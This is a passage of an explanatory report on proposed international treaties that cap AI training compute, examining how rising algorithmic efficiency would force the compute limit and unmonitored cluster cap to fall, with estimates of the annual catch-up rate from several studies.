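# Why limits on AI training compute become harder to enforce as training grows more efficient

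## What does the argument claim?

Several proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. A recurring argument about these treaties is that the limit would have to keep falling, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Each time the limit falls, the authorities have to police more developers and more hardware, and they need stronger powers to do it. Some drafters and some critics of these treaties rely on this argument.

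### Compute, chips and efficiency

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts repeatedly using a body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that "compute" alone can also mean the hardware, so "training compute" is more precise.

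The operations run on AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia designs most of them. Its H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and is used as a unit for measuring other chips, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. Developers connect chips into clusters so that many can work on one model at once. Training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), but a cluster of only a few can run the model afterwards. Running a trained model is called inference, and the treaty drafts mostly don't restrict it if the model itself is not dangerous.

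Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces with the methods and data of the day. It rises when somebody finds, for example, a better network design or a better way of selecting data. This lowers the compute requirement, which is the least training compute that will reach a given capability at a given date.

### Why drafters limit compute and not capability

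A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report. If the rule bans training above that amount, the threshold is a limit.

The drafters of limits on training compute are worried about what AI systems can do. In the most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the trained system. They limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the number of operations before the run starts, and an inspector can compare the estimate with the chips in the building.

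Testing a model after training and banning it if it fails would be too late for a treaty meant to stop anyone from ever having the dangerous model. Barnett points out that the weights (parameters) of the top published models come to around a terabyte, that ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips, and that no one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, add that a system might improve quickly during training. They compare the case with biological weapons, where regulators do not wait for somebody to build a weapon before they act.

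Compute also has practical advantages over data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. According to *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence*, AI hardware is detectable and quantifiable, its owners can exclude others from using it, and its supply chain is very concentrated. The website Keep the Future Human compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

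A limit on training compute can stand in for a limit on capability because more compute tends to produce a more capable model. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* explains that researchers have found scaling laws, regularities by which a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute grows. But the capability that a given amount of compute produces changes over time, and the whole argument rests on that change. A run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model today than it did in 2023, so a treaty that sets its limit as a number of operations allows slightly more capable models each year.

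### The main worked case

Scher and his co-authors belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They published their draft in November 2025. Its purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for as long as it takes to learn how to build it safely, potentially decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold vetoes over its technical body. The main numbers are these:

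| Activity | Size | Duty on member states |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibit it |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibit it |
| Training a model | Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report it, and start only with the approval of US and Chinese inspectors |
| Training a model | Below 10^22 FLOP | None |
| Keeping a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Place it in a declared, monitored site |

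The prohibition would have constrained developers from the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. They set the limit below current practice partly to leave a buffer for further gains in efficiency. The separate limit on post-training (further training of a model after its main run) covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so the drafters try only to prevent large modifications.

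The last row of the table sets the largest group of connected chips that may operate without monitoring, here called the cluster cap. It follows arithmetically from the limits. Sixteen H100s computing at 8-bit precision and busy half of the time perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. An unmonitored owner could thus do small training runs easily, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to a well-funded university lab's cluster.

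The drafters call these figures best guesses. They say they picked 16 partly because smaller clusters become increasingly infeasible to find, though they allow that the cap might have to drop to eight. The cap therefore starts close to the smallest size they think anyone can enforce, which leaves little room for the repeated cuts it will need.

The draft supplements these numbers with many other measures, including tracking of chip production, inspections and a ban on research that would make dangerous AI cheaper to train.

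### The five steps

Taken apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. Algorithmic efficiency rises from year to year. This is an empirical claim about the past together with a forecast.
2. The compute requirement for a fixed capability therefore falls. For a capability that some model has already reached, this follows by arithmetic from rising efficiency. For one that no model has reached, it is an extrapolation.
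3. The limit must fall with the compute requirement. Whether this is so depends on the treaty's goal.
4. As the limit falls, more developers, chips and sites come under it. The direction is arithmetic, while the size of the increase depends on who owns what, an empirical matter.
5. Enforcement then needs stronger powers. This is an empirical claim about what policing takes, with a political judgement mixed in about which powers count as stronger.

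Scher and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. This annual factor is the catch-up rate, g. If a capability requires C operations now, it will require C/g^t after t years. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60, a range wide enough to change the nature of the problem. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

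The formula does not give a value for C. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so the argument gives the rate at which the compute requirement falls but not where it starts. This matters most for deciding when to lower the limit. Suppose the treaty exists to keep everyone below a fixed level of dangerous capability. If the limit starts a hundred times below the compute required for that level, and the requirement falls threefold each year, the limit can stay the same for several years before the requirement reaches it. If the limit starts just below the requirement, it has to be lowered at once. Drafters who cannot tell which case applies, and who think exceeding the dangerous level would be fatal, have reason to lower the limit from the beginning, but this is a policy of caution that does not follow from efficiency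 alone. A law with a more modest aim, such as learning what the largest developers are doing, need not lower its threshold for this reason.

Barnett separates two problems covered by the phrase "the limit must fall." On monitored clusters, a dangerous model might become trainable with less than the permitted compute, and the remedy is to lower the compute limit. On unmonitored clusters, lowering that limit doesn't help by itself, because nobody is checking how much compute is used. There, the cluster cap has to shrink and someone has to find the chips.

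By the agreement's own figures, this could happen quickly. If the compute needed to train a given model falls to a third each year, 16 unmonitored H100s could train in about eight months, with next year's methods, a model that would take them two years today. To keep the barrier at two years, the cap would have to drop from 16 chips to about five. Scher and colleagues make the general point that the size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks in proportion to the compute requirement.

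The enforcement burden has two parts, the number of things to police and the powers needed to police them, and the argument needs evidence for both. Having more things to police might require only more inspectors, not stronger powers. The case for stronger powers is that small sites have to be found by different means from large ones. Inspectors can identify a data centre with 100,000 chips by its size and electricity use, but finding a few servers in an office requires sales records, reporting duties or searches.

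If training kept growing more efficient without interruption, Scher and colleagues write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett puts the breaking point at about the same stage, when a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. By then, control through compute has probably failed, however strong the enforcement powers.

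### Where the argument comes from

The idea of a falling ceiling predates the treaty drafts. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down large training runs, put a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and "move it downward over the coming years", because training algorithms would grow more efficient. The trade outlet Data Center Dynamics reproduced the passage in *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. The *Time* article already contained the first three steps of the argument, but it gave no figures for the ceiling or how fast it should fall.

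In the MAGIC proposal of October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues called for a single international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI, and a ban on all other training runs above a threshold, which they suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP. They conceded that a compute threshold might become unviable as advanced models grew smaller and cheaper to build, so they proposed lowering it over time.

A month later, one of them turned the idea into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which set a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP and a "Danger Threshold", above which regulation would begin, at 10^21 FLOP. Its summary states that both "will need to be lowered over time". The operative article is weaker because it contains no schedule for lowering the thresholds and no duty to do so. It says that dangerous systems will require less compute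 as algorithms improve, and it obliges states to meet at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold.

By 2025 the proposed remedy had shifted towards restricting research. Scher and colleagues would still allow the limits to be lowered. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need approval from the United States and China. But they cite the falling compute requirement mainly to justify restrictions on research, which they hope will stop the decline so that the limits don't have to keep being lowered. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, also combines the two measures. It suggests letting individuals own at most about eight H100s unmonitored and calls for a research ban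 as well, arguing that AI's need for enormous computing power "won't last forever".

Both 2023 proposals set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and so did the November 2025 proposal, although at a threefold annual catch-up rate a limit that held capability constant over those two years would have dropped to about 10^23. (The definitions differ a little, since Miotti counts 32-bit operations and Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents.) The drafters do not contradict themselves by keeping the same number, because they based it on the models of the day and none claims to know where the dangerous level lies. But it does suggest that they have not yet applied the arithmetic of the third step to their own limits.

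Barnett's August 2026 paper states the argument most clearly and includes it in a longer list of ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The paper does not independently confirm the earlier work, since Barnett works at MIRI and co-authored the 2025 agreement, just as Miotti co-authored the MAGIC proposal. The argument has been developed by a small group of people, most of whom already favoured a halt.

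### What people conclude from it

Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips and building monitoring tools now, before anyone has decided on a halt. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a method, and he sees no clear signal that would warn governments before the point of no return.

Others in online debates about AI safety start from the same premise but argue against attempting a long halt. If AI becomes easier to build whatever governments do, they say, a ban on large clusters would delay it less than supporters expect, and the effort would be better directed at preparing society for capable AI. *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the enforcement itself. Its author searched for months for a technical way to block only the excessively risky uses of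 AI chips while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. This objection would become stronger each time the cap on cluster size was lowered, though it does not depend on rising efficiency.

Someone can also share many of these worries and still want the option of a halt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that restraint could concentrate power and build up "overhangs", stored-up progress that later harms a society that has not adapted to it. It still argues that we should try hard to be able to restrain AI development.

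## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

The treaty drafters' threefold catch-up rate applies to language models released up to 2023. Most estimates for newer models are higher, with central values from about 6× to 60× a year. The error ranges are very wide, and one includes no progress at all.

### Catching up with the frontier and moving it

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two things, which Aaron Scher, first author of the 2025 treaty draft, distinguishes in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods speed up improvement in the best models, for a given growth in compute.

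Catch-up is easier to observe than frontier progress because it can be measured from each model's release date, test scores and estimated training compute. Frontier progress depends on a counterfactual, such as what a developer in 2012 would have achieved using today's compute with 2012 methods. Researchers estimate this by training families of small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

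A limit on training depends on the catch-up rate, which determines how little compute will reach the level of ability the treaty fixes. Figures for the frontier alone don't show how little compute a developer would now need to match last year's best model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress at the frontier had sped up on three of four measures of capability, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

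The two rates can differ in either direction. Catch-up may be faster because later developers can train on the outputs of a model that already has the capability, and because they know it is possible. But if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, better methods matter most there.

A treaty is meant to prevent a level of capability that no model has reached yet. Anson Ho, who reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in 2026, points out that training on a stronger model's outputs lets a small model match existing abilities with little compute but doesn't produce abilities beyond them. Catch-up rates measured on existing capabilities therefore probably overstate how fast the compute requirement is falling for a capability that no model has, though nobody has measured by how much.

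### The historical baseline

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a scaling law to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, relating how well a model predicts text to its number of parameters and amount of training data. They also included a term for time, which measures how much better later models do than earlier ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data. The fitted value of this term gives the rate of progress.

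The estimated compute requirement halves about every eight months, falling by nearly 3× a year and by a factor of about 22,000 over the whole period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2× to 6× a year. Using updated data, Ho's review reports the same central estimate but a much wider 95% interval, from 1.5× to 64×.

The fit in Ho's paper assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which he himself calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this could bias the result a long way in either direction, with the true growth rate perhaps as much as nine times slower. If that refers to the exponential rate, 3× a year would become about 1.13×. It is also hard to tell from past releases whether more compute or better methods produced an improvement, because developers were increasing their compute and improving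 their methods every year.

The paper also covers only pre-training, the main training run, and only the period before reasoning models arrived. Even if its figure is right for that period, it leaves out much of what developers have done since.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because weak models score close to zero on a hard one and strong models soon get nearly everything right. This makes it difficult to track one level of capability for long.

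*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve in capability minus difficulty and equal 50% when the two match. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, an old model and a new one can be compared on this scale even if nobody ran both on the same test.

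They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute with the same recipe (methods and data), and b is the quality of that recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k requires several models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. The team had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

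That number is too uncertain to rely on. It depends entirely on twelve models from one company, and a small error in k changes it a lot because k divides the exponent. With Δb held at 0.297, the k of 0.20 from Llama 2 gives 4.4× a year, while the 0.12 from Llama 3.1 gives 12×. In the full calculation Δb changes as well, and Llama 2 gives 4× while Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The 95% intervals across the three families range from 1× to 50×. The team distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

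The same paper's central estimate rises to 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×, if one follows the models with the best training recipes at each date instead of those with the highest capability. This estimate may suit a treaty better, because anyone trying to train a dangerous model below the limit would want the best recipe available.

### Lines through the cheapest models

Scher used a more direct method, combining Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, in steps of five points, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through them on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of that line is the catch-up rate at that level.

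The models date from March 2023 to September 2025, and the estimated annual declines in required compute vary widely. They are 8.6× at 20 points on the index, 210× at 25 points, nearly 30,000× at 45 points, and 2.1× at 50 points. The 50-point estimate is based on two models released five weeks apart, and no estimate uses more than eight models.

The median of Scher's slopes is 16× a year. Their average on the logarithmic scale, weighted by how informative he judged each level to be, is 57×, which he rounds to 60×. That average depends a good deal on the extreme slope at the 45-point level. Without that level, his published slopes and weights give an average of about 25×, while the median stays close to 16×, so the median is the better summary of his data. His overall judgement, which also draws on earlier research, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

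The method is prone to picking up errors because it always takes the lowest compute figure at each capability level. A model whose compute has been underestimated therefore sets a new record and tilts the trend line. An early version of the analysis gave rates as high as 200× because of a couple of such entries, which Scher later corrected. Short gaps between releases can also distort the estimate. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Annualised, this is a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times a year. The gap reflects a difference in how efficiently the two developers worked, not methods improving at that rate.

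### The Qwen comparison

As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Multiplying these numbers and adding a tenth for post-training gives 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

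Qwen3-30B-A3B followed about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, so it takes much less compute to train. Scher puts its training compute at 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an elevenfold reduction, and in its reasoning mode it scores higher than the older model. That rate equals about 47× a year. At 3× a year, the same reduction would have taken more than two years.

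Some of the compute saved in training is used to run the model instead. On the index, the newer model produced about 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the newer model cost $38, compared with $3.40 for the older one. But he also compared the two base models, before Alibaba's post-training, and found them very close in ability, so longer reasoning can't explain all of the saving.

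Scher chose these two partly because both were near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out. The comparison shows that a fall this fast has happened at least once, but not that it is typical.

### The dispute over Scher's estimate

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, gave the most useful criticism in the comments on Scher's post. He first objected that two models were driving the results. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had a reputation for using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next developer to match them was bound to look very efficient. He thought there should be separate figures for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

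Scher reran the analysis without the suspect models. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he thought the average had dropped a lot for the removal of what was really one data point, Grok 3. He was more troubled by how widely the slopes varied. They ran from 1.15× a year to more than 19,000×, depending on the capability level and which compute estimates Scher used, and reached absurd values once Grok 4 was included. He argued that a method this sensitive to small choices is unreliable. Scher replied that he wasn't confident in any particular number either, but that even the low end of his results was mostly above 3×.

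A related weakness is the lack of compute data for closed models. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may well have used less compute, but Scher left it out because there was no good estimate of how much it used. If it did use less, including it would have made the line at that level start lower and fall less steeply.

Shah also doubted that equal scores mean equal ability. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both make recent models look more capable than they are and so inflate the catch-up rate. This objection seems right, and it matters for a treaty because the drafters are worried about dangerous abilities, not scores. The size of the effect is hard to estimate. Ho guesses that it should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since models do carry over some of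 what they learn to other tasks.

Scher and Shah also disagreed about inference. Recent models get part of their score by reasoning for longer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Scher considered this a minor issue because most tasks are cheap to run in absolute terms, and he cited a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah answered that the cost of running models does matter for tasks at the edge of what they can do, which is where he thought attention should be. He has a point about measuring economic progress, but a treaty limit counts only training operations, so shifting work from training to inference lets developers reach the same capability with less of the compute that the limit counts.

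By the end, their views were close. Shah agreed that catch-up was much faster than 3× a year, and both wrote down a forecast.

### Can the two forecasts be settled?

Both forecasts start from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025. It scored 65.9 on the index, and Epoch estimates that its training used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The two forecasters predicted the least compute anyone would have used, by 29 September 2026, to train a model scoring 65.

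| | Central forecast (FLOP) | Implied fall in a year | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 20× | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 13× | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 |

The date has passed, so somebody could in principle settle the matter by listing the models released by then that score at least 65, calculating each model's compute from its published parameter and token counts, and taking the lowest compute figure.

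The current rankings would not be enough to check the forecasts. Scher expected the mix of benchmarks in the index to change over time, and a score of 65 on a revised index would represent a different ability. The candidates therefore need scores on the December 2025 edition. If those aren't available, one could score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on a newer edition and use its result as the threshold. Compute is harder to establish, because developers of closed models often don't publish enough to calculate it. The forecasts are about the minimum compute, so a single underestimate could decide the result. Somebody would have to check the model with the lowest estimate by hand, as Scher did with his outliers.

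Any answer between 6 × 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP falls inside both forecasters' intervals, so it would hardly separate them. It would better test the drafters' old baseline, under which the requirement falls by 3× a year. At that rate, the smallest model would have taken about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above Shah's interval. Shah, the more sceptical of the two, had therefore given that rate or anything slower only about a one in ten chance on this measure, though he added that the measure tends to run faster than what he would count as true catch-up.

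### Better data or better algorithms?

After reviewing the literature, Ho's best guess was that training efficiency, including post-training, grows 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He warned that this guess could change from day to day. He also thought the figure looked odd, because OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at 10× a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, even though the two networks look fairly similar.

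Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gain in training efficiency came from better data. Early developers trained on raw web pages, while later ones filter the text heavily, mix it carefully and add large amounts of material written by other models or paid experts. Millidge allows that new network designs and training procedures had begun to contribute more by 2025.

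*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Patel and Han in September 2026, compared the gains from better data with those from better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public text dataset. They trained models on combinations from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP per run, six years of better data were worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and six years of better model recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase.

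Together, the improvements came to only 1.57× a year. Over six years that is a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 you get by multiplying 12 by 3.7. The yearly rate is the lowest of the recent measurements, and Patel and Han give several reasons to expect a low result. Their training runs were tiny, and they tried only one recipe and one text collection for each year, not necessarily the best. They also left out expert-written data, machine-written data and post-training, which has produced many of the gains of the last two years.

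Steven Byrnes reaches a similar view by a different method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that, excluding the transformer itself, changes to the core learning method since 2018 have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten in total, or around 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original run. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving over seven years might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from fitting the software to the chips, and 8× from better data. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations needed, together by 40× over seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

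That is very close to Patel and Han's result, but the breakdown is a guess by someone who says he has no experience of training language models. Both figures also concern GPT-2's level of ability and small amounts of compute, so they are weak evidence about a model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

Where the gains come from affects who can use them. Anyone can download the public text collections that Patel and Han tested, so a small group working in secret would have those gains from the start. Buying expert-written data, on which the leading companies spend billions of dollars a year, would be much harder for it. Some of the gain measured at the frontier may reach such a group only through the outputs of published models, or not at all.

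### Gains that appear only in large runs

The other possible answer to Ho's puzzle is that the saving from a new method depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain reported in the 2024 paper by measuring the contributions of individual innovations. They trained small models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same accuracy.

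Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested innovations reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7. Including other papers' estimates for innovations that couldn't be tested brings the total to about 76×. That averages only 1.5× a year from 2012 to 2023 and leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

They found much of the missing gain by varying the scale of training runs. The transformer replaced an older network design, the LSTM, and its advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, gives a gap of 352×. Another 3.7× comes from a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between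 model size and data. Everything else contributes 2.6×. The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The transformer and the 2022 correction, whose gains both depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

This suggests that the historical 3× may not measure catch-up properly. In a thought experiment by Byrnes, developers switch to the transformer in 2018, change nothing afterwards and merely train larger models each year. Their advantage over the LSTM grows every year, so a fit with a time term shows steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody has found a way to reach any given capability with less compute since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues show the same thing with one series of modern models, whose efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Scher's lines don't have this particular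 flaw, because they hold capability fixed and record a gain only when somebody has trained a model that reaches it with less compute.

It also suggests that the fall should slow as training runs get smaller. A new method that saves a lot of compute in a run of 10^24 FLOP may save much less in one of 10^20. Once the compute needed for a capability has dropped a long way, each further method of this kind lowers it by less, so a constant annual rate would overstate the fall in later years.

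How far this should reassure a treaty's inspectors depends on what counts as small. The draft agreement regulates runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards, about where the extrapolation shows large savings. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP. The result for 2023 therefore extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude and is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve. The team ran no experiments on data, where the pattern may be reversed. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large models have enough capacity to absorb poor text without harm. If so, small runs would keep benefiting from better data while gaining less from better network designs.

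### Low, middle and high rates

The newest research hasn't narrowed the range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips or researchers. Tadepalli took the model's rate of efficiency progress from existing studies, which he found to disagree by an order of magnitude. That rate added more uncertainty to his results than all other sources combined.

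Three rates cover what the evidence reasonably allows.

| Catch-up rate | Time for the requirement to halve | Time for it to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 3× a year | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| Middle: 10× a year | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| High: 60× a year | 2.0 months | 6.8 months |

The low rate is the drafters' own. Patel and Han's 1.57× and the 2.1× of Gundlach and colleagues are lower, but both leave out post-training and training on the outputs of stronger models, which somebody trying to catch up would certainly use. Two other findings support a rate near 3×. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard knowledge test, from which Ho calculates a gain of 2× to 5× a year. The cost of running open models of a given quality, after allowing for cheaper hardware, has also fallen by about 3× a year, though that measures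 inference, not training. A rate of 2× remains possible, since Ho's and Scher's 80% intervals both begin there.

The middle rate is based on Ho's best guess. Shah's forecast of 13× and Scher's median of 16× are a little higher, and the *Rosetta Stone* estimate of 6× is a little lower. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies rely heavily on the same Epoch compute estimates and use many of the same benchmarks.

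The high rate, 60× per year, is Scher's weighted average. Shah's forecast, read as a rate, has an 80% interval from about 4× to 63×, so even the critic did not rule out 60× for a single year. But nobody has seen such a fast fall last for long. Scher's data span two and a half years, and many of his lines cover only a few months. Three years at 60× would cut the compute requirement by a factor of 216,000, and nothing in the record supports that. The high rate is a reasonable worry for the next year or two. Over longer periods, and for capabilities that no model has yet reached, the low and middle rates are better supported.

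## How far and how soon would the limits have to fall?

A catch-up rate does not by itself tell anyone when a limit will stop working. For that, one also needs R0, today's compute requirement for the capability the drafters want to prevent. A fixed limit L works for as long as it stays below the requirement, which is R0/g^t after t years at a catch-up rate of g. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the time the limit lasts:

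T = ln(R0 / L) / ln(g)

Suppose training a model with the dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today. That is a thousand times the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so if the requirement falls 10× a year, it reaches the limit in three years. The table gives the time for other rates, including 20×, Scher's overall estimate. Its last column shows how long the requirement then takes to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, below which developers need not report a training run.

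| Catch-up rate | Years to fall from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP | Years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 10× a year | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 20× a year | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 60× a year | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Once the limit has to start falling, it must fall by a factor of g every year. If g is 10, a limit set just under the requirement in January will be almost ten times the requirement by the next January. A committee that meets once a year would therefore have to start each year with the limit at no more than a tenth of the requirement.

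The proposed limits start at very different levels. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI treaties, lists four proposals that ban training above a stated amount of compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* at 10^27. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, so the table's middle column also shows how much more time the lowest gives than the highest. The difference is more than six years if training efficiency grows 3× a year, and about 20 months if it grows 60× a year.

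### The unknown starting point

The 10^27 in these examples is only an illustration, because nobody knows R0. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that scaling laws don't determine R0, because somebody would still have to connect a model's score on its training task to a real-world ability. The laws also assume fixed methods and data, and that assumption doesn't hold while the requirement is falling.

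In 2023, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute "transformative" AI would need, meaning AI whose effects would compare with the industrial revolution. It asked how much compute a model would need before an expert judge could no longer tell its scientific writing from a human's. The answer depends on how much text the judge gets to read, which a staff poll put anywhere from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (an 80% interval). Another input, how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one, ranged from about 10× to 290×. Epoch treated the result as a soft upper bound and shifted it downwards using a rule of thumb. It then combined this estimate with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. The resulting arrival dates had a median of 2029 but ran from 2025 at the tenth percentile to 2084 at the ninetieth, which is too wide a range to base a treaty limit on.

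R0 also depends on which capability counts as dangerous. Barnett includes models that could substantially help to build a catastrophic successor, and models that someone could modify into either kind. A treaty has to consider the lowest requirement among these, which may be well below the requirement for superintelligence.

Not knowing R0 matters more when progress is slow. Each factor of ten in R0 moves the date by 2.1 years if progress is 3× a year, by one year at 10×, and by less than seven months at 60×. A good estimate of R0 would therefore be very useful to the people setting the limit if progress is slow. If it is very fast, they would have to act within a few years almost whatever R0 is. If R0 is below 10^24, the formula gives a negative time, which means the proposed limit is already too high.

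### Why the cluster cap has to fall as well

On unmonitored chips, the only barrier is the time a run would take on the largest permitted cluster. A cluster of N H100-equivalents, working at a fraction u of its 16-bit speed for D seconds, performs

N × 9.9 × 10^14 × u × D

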